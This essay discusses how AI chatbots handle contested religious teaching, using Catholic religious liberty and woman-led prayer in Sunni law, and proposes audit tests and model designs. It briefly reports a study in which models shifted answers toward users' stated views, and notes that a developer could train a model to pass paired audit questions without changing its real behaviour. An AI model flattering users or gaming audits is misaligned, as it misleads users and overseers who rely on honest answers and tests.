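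A deferential chatbot in 1955 would have told a Catholic student that the Church regarded religious freedom as a concession, and it would have been right about the mainstream. Ten years later, it would have given nearly the opposite answer. Such a chatbot would reflect a change once the authorities had decided on it, but it could hinder the change earlier, while the people who will one day decide are still learning what the options are. American bishops knew Murray's argument and had lived under the arrangement he described. If they had learned only the standard answer, Murray might have had fewer allies in 1963.

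Still, Murray's case is weaker evidence than it seems that deference can freeze a tradition. His superiors stopped him from publishing, which is a stronger restraint than a chatbot leaving him out, and his reading won anyway. But people remember Murray because he succeeded. If other theologians fell silent in the 1950s and their arguments were forgotten, we probably wouldn't know about them.

Not everyone thinks the declaration was a good outcome. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre of France held that it contradicted earlier popes and brought the liberalism of the French Revolution into the Church. The Society of Saint Pius X, which he founded in 1970, still rejects the declaration's teaching on religious liberty. Lefebvre's followers believe that Murray succeeded in importing liberal values and that more deference would have protected the Church. The philosopher Thomas Pink argues that the declaration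 limits only what states may do and leaves the Church's older claims over baptised Christians intact, which would mean the bishops changed less than either side believes.

The declaration claims to develop the teaching of recent popes and to leave untouched the traditional doctrine on society's duty towards the true religion. Murray argued from Catholic premises, and what he had learned from living in America does not disqualify his argument, since internal critics may learn from abroad. But those who think he misread Leo XIII will not accept that those premises support his conclusion. The bishops' vote settled what the Church teaches, but Catholics still disagree about whether that teaching was imported.

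### In defence of deference

The best argument for deference starts with what believers want. Someone who asks whether an injection has broken their fast wants a ruling they can act on. Most Sunni scholars hold that a person without legal training should follow a qualified jurist rather than weigh the evidence alone. A model that answers with five opinions and their histories gives that person an academic survey instead of a ruling to follow.

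Scholars within a tradition also have their own reasons for setting opinions aside. Muslim jurists call an opinion *shadhdh*, or anomalous, when it departs too far from established evidence or from other jurists. Many also hold that a later generation's consensus settles a disagreement among earlier scholars. By that standard, Abu Thawr's permission has no force today. A model that revives it in the tradition's name because it appears in an old book leaves out centuries of deliberation.

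Ahmad points out that in Islamic ethics a person who issues a ruling answers for it to the community and to God. Developers, institutions and the people who chose the data share responsibility for what a chatbot says, and the user has nobody to appeal to. Altman told Carlson that he was the person to hold accountable for ChatGPT's moral decisions, but no Sunni community can remove him. A chatbot should therefore be slow to tell believers that their scholars are mistaken.

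These arguments are strong when a user asks what they should do and their tradition has a settled answer. The model should then normally give that answer first and say that it is settled. The arguments are much weaker when the user asks what the tradition's scholars have thought, or whether anyone has ever disagreed, because an answer that left out Abu Thawr would be wrong.

The appeal to consensus is also weaker than it seems, because Muslim jurists disagree about when consensus settles a question. Some deny that a later agreement can cancel an earlier dispute. If a model treats the question as closed, its answer assumes that these jurists are wrong about method, and a user who sees only the ruling won't know about the disagreement.

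If a model's lack of accountability means it has no standing to revive an opinion, it seems to have no standing to declare one dead either. When a local imam leaves out a dissent, the omission affects one congregation, and a visiting scholar can mention the dissent the following week. ChatGPT answers millions of questions about Islam a week, and no scholar can correct every answer that leaves one out.

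Jewish law shows that a tradition can defer to the majority and still preserve minority opinions, which reformers and traditionalists could both use. A passage in the Mishnah, the rabbinic collection of law from about the year 200, explains why the rabbis recorded these opinions. One reason is that a later court might want to rely on them. Rabbi Judah's reason is more conservative. If someone later presents a rejected view as authentic tradition, others can show that the sages had considered it and turned it down.

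A model could easily do the same. It could give the ruling, add a sentence on who dissented and why most jurists rejected their view, and leave the rest for a user who asks. People learning from the model would then know about the other opinion and could read it, though the minority's share in the worked example wouldn't recover if they all followed the ruling anyway.

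## Tests that separate imported values from internal criticism

Even when a model names dissenting jurists, a critic can suspect that values from outside the tradition guided which ones it chose. Religious communities have long had the same problem with their own reformers. Two converts to Catholicism gave well-known accounts of how to tell legitimate change from corruption: John Henry Newman, who left the Church of England in 1845, and Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher and former Marxist.

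### Newman's seven notes

Protestants objected that Rome had added doctrines the first Christians never held, and Newman wanted to answer them before he converted. According to the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales' *Development of Doctrine*, he wrote his essay on the subject in six months and published it unfinished. He first called his seven criteria "tests" and later, more cautiously, "notes". The revised text of 1878, in Newman Reader's *Chapter 5. Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*, compares a doctrine to a living thing, which may change greatly as it grows and still be the same animal. A genuine development:

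1. keeps the original type
2. continues the principles behind the doctrine
3. absorbs outside material without falling apart
4. follows logically from earlier teaching
5. has early anticipations
6. protects earlier teaching and does not reverse it
7. stays vigorous over a long time

Newman's third note counts against rejecting a reading merely because of where it came from. He thought that no idea had ever thrived and lasted without taking in something from outside.

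Newman also warned that a tradition can look faithful and still be corrupt. Augustus kept Rome's consuls and tribunes while he turned the republic into a monarchy, which Newman considered a real corruption. A model could do something similar to Sunni law by keeping all its Arabic terms but changing the law's reasoning. The Samaritans looked faithful to the original religion because they accepted the Law of Moses and refused to add the Prophets, but Newman thought this refusal was itself a corruption.

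Woman-led prayer does fairly well on the fifth note, since Abu Thawr and al-Tabari anticipated it early, in the way Newman had in mind. The sixth is harder to apply. A defender of the prohibition can say that permission reverses a settled rule, while a reformer can say that it extends what the Prophet told Umm Waraqa. Newman met the same difficulty over devotion to Mary. Protestants and Catholics agreed that a true development cannot undermine what came before it, but disagreed about whether this devotion drew believers away from Christ.

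Newman's notes measure faithfulness to an original idea, not truth. He even argued that Lutheranism had turned into unbelief by faithfully developing Luther's own principles. A test for imported values should likewise leave open whether the reform is good. A sceptic may also doubt that Newman's criteria would ever have counted against the Catholic Church, since he was about to join it when he wrote them.

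### MacIntyre on traditions in crisis

MacIntyre held that people always reason by standards that some tradition has taught them, and that nobody can judge between traditions from a neutral position outside them. He used the term *epistemological crisis* for times when a tradition's standards fail and its members face problems they cannot solve in the usual ways. *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019) lists MacIntyre's three requirements for resolving such a crisis. The members must solve the problem, explain why their earlier beliefs were open to this kind of failure, and fit both the solution and the explanation into the tradition's larger story.

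Internal critics may borrow a solution from a rival tradition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* explains that much depends on whether people who see a failure in their own tradition are willing to consider a rival's answer. John Courtney Murray's argument for religious liberty fits this account quite well. He drew on what he had seen in America and connected his solution to a fifth-century pope. He also argued that the popes' condemnations were aimed at a different kind of liberalism, an explanation Archbishop Lefebvre would have rejected.

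But the members have to recognise that they are in a crisis. Most Sunnis do not think the rule on prayer creates a problem they cannot solve. If a model speaking in the voice of Sunni law told a user that the tradition must resolve its tension over women's leadership, it would be declaring a crisis for people who deny having one. Wadud, as a Muslim, could make the same claim, and other Muslims could decide whether to agree.

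A reader can check some of these criteria in a model's answer, including whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether an early anticipation exists. The reader can also check MacIntyre's second requirement by looking at how the answer explains the mainstream view. An answer that attributes the prohibition only to patriarchy has not explained how a competent jurist could have believed it. Nobody can tell from an answer whether a tradition will absorb an idea or whether the idea will last, because that depends on what believers do for generations. Newman noted that logical argument "can be taken and made use of by minds who are personally strangers" to an idea, so a well-reasoned answer is weak evidence that the model understands the tradition.

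### Four tests an auditor could run

An auditor could turn these criteria into tests of provenance, direction, symmetry and recognition. Nobody appears to have run all four on a language model.

An audit should use answers that the model writes itself. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that an audit based on ready-made answers can miss failures that occur only when the model composes its own. An auditor should therefore ask questions as a user would, repeat each one many times and turn off the model's memory of earlier conversations.

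#### Provenance

The auditor asks the model who has held the reading, in which text and for what reasons, then checks the sources. A citation counts only if the person belonged to the tradition and held the view the model attributes to them. The reading that permits women to lead prayer passes because al-Mawardi recorded Abu Thawr's argument for it.

Passing the test doesn't show why the model chose the reading, and the test can fail a reading unfairly. All internal criticism was new once. For example, Mohammad Fadel's suggestion that woman-led prayer could be a "beautiful innovation" would have had no provenance when he made it. A strict auditor would also reject practices that nobody wrote down, which probably include much of what women did in their own homes and mosques.

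#### Direction

Many religious critics, like the Franciscans, ask for more discipline. Some Buddhist monks object to other monks handling money, and some Muslim jurists think Islamic banks charge interest under another name. If a model voices only liberal critics, something other than the tradition's record is probably guiding it.

Suppose an auditor finds ten disputes with documented internal criticism, and the criticism is liberal half the time. A model that follows the record gives the liberal reading with a probability of 0.5 on each dispute, and an importing model does so with a probability of 0.9. Each liberal answer is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to come from the importing model. Each other answer is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. If *k* of the ten answers are liberal,

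odds in favour of importing = 1.8^*k* × 0.2^(10 − *k*)

Nine liberal answers give 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1 in favour. Five give about 165 to 1 against. The last column of the table shows what happens if documented criticism is in fact liberal 80% of the time:

| Liberal answers | Record 50% liberal | Record 80% liberal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 to 1 against | 18 to 1 against |
| 7 | 2 to 1 against | 3.5 to 1 against |
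| 8 | 4 to 1 in favour | 1.6 to 1 against |
| 9 | 40 to 1 in favour | 1.4 to 1 in favour |
| 10 | 357 to 1 in favour | 3 to 1 in favour |

The probability that the model imports values depends both on these odds and on how likely importing seemed beforehand. Someone who started at 4 to 1 against importing should end up, after nine liberal answers, at about 10 to 1 in favour. The calculation compares only two kinds of model, and a model that imported values less consistently would be harder to detect.

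The multiplication is valid only if the ten answers are independent. If all ten questions concern women in worship, the answers might all come from a single habit. In the extreme case, ten liberal answers would count as one, and the odds would be 1.8 to 1 instead of 357 to 1. The disputes should therefore cover unrelated subjects, such as property, ritual, punishment, family and war. Asking one question a hundred times measures the model's answer to it more precisely but does not add another dispute.

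The baseline is a bigger problem, as the last column shows. An auditor could count critics, books or centuries and get a different figure each time. English-language writing probably gives too much space to liberal critics, while a collection like al-Maktaba al-Shamila gives too much to strict ones. It would help if scholars from both camps agreed on the disputes before seeing any answers, and if the auditor published the odds for several baselines. The auditor should also check which disputes received liberal answers, since a model could give the expected five liberal answers on the wrong disputes.

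Existing methods for detecting bias don't supply the baseline. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) tested whether an outsider could tell that someone had given a model hidden religious instructions, such as to be a Christian who believes in the truth of the Bible. The test converted the model's answers from before and after the change to vectors and compared them, then shuffled the answers between the two groups to see how large a difference chance would produce. For GPT-4o, the method detected 73 of 77 changes and raised one false alarm in 23 unchanged cases. It could expose a company that quietly altered its religious chatbot, but it would miss a bias that was there from the start because it detects only changes.

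An auditor can partly avoid the baseline by inventing a dispute. The auditor gives the model two sets of texts, with the stronger evidence on the liberal side, and asks which reading the tradition supports. The auditor then swaps the evidence and asks again. A model that follows the tradition's reasons should change its answer, while one that favors a particular conclusion should not. This comes closest to testing the selection claim directly, though a model may weigh supplied evidence carefully and still choose badly when it relies on memory.

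#### Symmetry

MacIntyre argued that liberalism began as a rejection of tradition but became one itself, because liberals never settled their arguments about their supposedly universal principles. If he is right, a model can criticise liberalism from within too. The auditor asks the model to speak as a Sunni about what Sunnis get wrong on women in mosques, then as a liberal about what liberals get wrong on conservative mosques. A liberal has grounds for such criticism, since freedom of association is a reason to let a congregation choose its own prayer leader. The auditor compares the length and force of the two answers and notes whether the model adds disclaimers or steps out of its role to argue back.

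A gap in scores could have a cause other than imported values. Liberals publish a lot of self-criticism, so a model may have learned more of it. In much of it, liberals fault each other for not being liberal enough, so the auditor also has to ask for criticism that they are too liberal. Equal scores don't rule out imported values either. A model that readily criticises every tradition treats them alike, but it may be applying a liberal ideal to all of them, since constant self-criticism is arguably one. A company could also train its model to do well on paired questions without changing the model's unprompted choices.

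#### Recognition

The auditor mixes the model's reading with readings by human scholars and shows them to informed adherents without saying who wrote each one. At least half of these adherents should reject the model's conclusion. All of them judge whether each reading is a position someone could hold within the tradition, even if it is mistaken.

Some opponents of woman-led prayer have effectively done this already. Zaid Shakir argues against the Umm Waraqa report but treats it as evidence that a jurist has to answer, and Hamza Yusuf said that views within Islam had always varied. TROID would presumably refuse, because it holds that nothing can become part of the religion if it wasn't part of it in the Prophet's time.

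That refusal shows how the test can go wrong. Opponents may withhold recognition because it is the most effective way to discredit a critic, as Uma Narayan's critics did when they called her feminism Western. If the test required everyone's agreement, the strictest faction would have a veto, and the tradition could stop changing. Murray might well have failed before a panel of Roman theologians in 1955. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and recognise a fluent argument that no member of the tradition has ever made.

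The permission for woman-led prayer does well on the provenance test and reasonably well on the recognition test, so a critic has little basis for calling the reading foreign. The critic may still suspect that the model habitually favors liberal or Western readings, which an auditor can investigate only by collecting its answers on many subjects.

### Four ways to build a model

A developer who takes both worries seriously has roughly four designs to choose from, and each treats the question about prayer differently.

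A model that gives only the mainstream reading states the rule of the four schools. This avoids importing a liberal preference here, though someone outside the tradition still chose whose mainstream to use. The policy's worst problem is that it freezes the tradition by leaving out dissent. If the user asks whether anyone has ever disagreed, the model must either break the policy or mislead them.

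A model that gives a range of readings reports the rule, names Abu Thawr and al-Tabari, explains the disagreement over the word *dar* and adds that no surviving Sunni school follows either jurist. This approach does best on freezing. An outside preference can still affect which dissenters the model includes, how much space they get and whether their argument comes last, where readers may remember it. Razeghi's argument also applies here, because an instruction to report each reading's standing leaves the model to judge what that standing is. A traditional scholar can at least find the names in the answer and dispute the model's judgement.

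Following the user's own school lets the believer choose the authority. This works well where the schools differ. For example, Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists generally approve of a woman leading other women in prayer, while Maliki jurists generally reject it. But all four schools agree on mixed congregations, so the user gets the same answer as from the mainstream design and never learns of the dissent. There is a different risk when users describe their own views instead of naming a school. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a model can seem varied across all its users while telling each of them what they already believe. In the paper's small test on contested values, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both moved towards the user's stated view and did poorly at revising their answers only for good reasons.

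In the last design, open advocacy, the model says that it finds Abu Thawr's argument stronger, that this is its own assessment, and that the four schools disagree. It isn't importing values in the sense of presenting an outside view as the tradition's. But the same opinion would reach millions of believers from a speaker who belongs to no congregation, and they may repeat it without mentioning that it was the model's own assessment. A model that advocated the prohibition would raise the same concern.

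Presenting the range of readings seems the best default. When the user has named a school, a model can answer from that school and still include a sentence on serious dissent. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly ask models to state the limits of any view they give and to disclose disagreement. Advocacy is easier to defend when the user has asked what the model thinks.

### Would a less Western model respect human rights less?

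All four designs assume that a model may report whatever a tradition teaches. Some researchers worry about what happens when models lean less towards the West. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) put World Values Survey questions to five models that are now old and measured how closely each model's answers resembled those of people in Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) countries. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. On a sample of 150 answers, these verdicts matched human ones 91% of the time.

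Zhou and colleagues report that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. The full results are less tidy. The table gives the percentage of answers judged to violate each document:

| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
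| Llama 3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |

The 2% to 4% gap comes from comparing BLOOM and Qwen with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which had the strongest Western lean, was almost level with Qwen on the Universal Declaration and did worse than BLOOM on all three regional charters, though sometimes only slightly. It also agreed with one of the two sexist statements the paper highlights, that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. GPT-4 may have done best because it was more capable and more carefully trained, not because it was more Western.

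Some of the verdicts are doubtful too. The judges counted as a violation the answer from GPT-4 and BLOOM that opposition candidates are fairly often prevented from running in elections, although that answer describes an abuse without approving of it. They also counted Llama 3's agreement with the statement "the only acceptable religion is my religion". Many believers would agree with that statement and still defend their neighbours' right to worship. A developer who trained a model on such verdicts to protect religious freedom could remove ordinary religious conviction from its answers.

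The study therefore gives little reason to think that a model must become more Western to respect human rights. But it raises a fair question about what a model should do when a tradition's mainstream, or one of its reformers, supports something cruel.

### A universal minimum

One answer is to set a minimum that no tradition can override. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers already need one and should defend it openly instead of presenting it as a temporary exception to respect for diversity. They cite surveys in which very large populations accept hitting children, beating wives in some circumstances, or executing people for apostasy. A model that faithfully reflected every population would endorse these practices wherever they were popular. Their minimum is competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for cultural differences beyond that.

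Kazeev and Phan raise the objection that any such minimum is itself an import, since their own list looks like a bundle of Western, post-Enlightenment values. MacIntyre would add that no one can draw up the list from outside all traditions. Kazeev and Phan reply that each item can be judged by something other than popularity. For instance, the accuracy of a statement depends on the facts, whatever the local majority believes.

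This reply works for accuracy and honesty, which religious scholars also value. Hadith scholars, for example, spent centuries checking who had really said what. But the reply doesn't cover the cases that make a minimum seem necessary. Kazeev and Phan concede that values such as gender roles have no such external benchmark. A model can describe caste segregation accurately, honestly and competently and still recommend it. To rule that out, a developer needs a moral premise about how people should treat each other, and the charge of importing values applies fully to that premise.

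The history of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights suggests that a shared minimum can have support from inside several traditions. In 1948, 48 of the United Nations' 58 members voted for it and none voted against. Saudi Arabia, one of eight that abstained, objected among other things to the right to change one's religion. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, used the Qur'an to defend that right. But Khan belonged to the Ahmadiyya movement, which most Muslims regard as outside Islam, and in 1974 Pakistan amended its constitution to declare Ahmadis non-Muslims. Many Muslims would therefore deny that his argument came from a fellow Muslim, even though its premises were Islamic.

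A developer can impose a minimum standard without claiming that every tradition agrees with it. The standard should limit what the model recommends in its own voice and what it helps people do, not what it reports. When asked about apostasy in Islam, the model can report the classical penalty and the scholars who dissented from it, and add that it will not help anyone punish a person for leaving the religion. If it said that Islam has always protected the freedom to leave, it would be attributing the developer's standard to the jurists.

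The scope of a developer's minimum standards matters as much as whether the developer states them. A ban on helping with violence or coercion doesn't affect whether a woman may lead a willing congregation in prayer, but a rule that women and men must have the same roles everywhere would settle that question regardless of the evidence from hadith.
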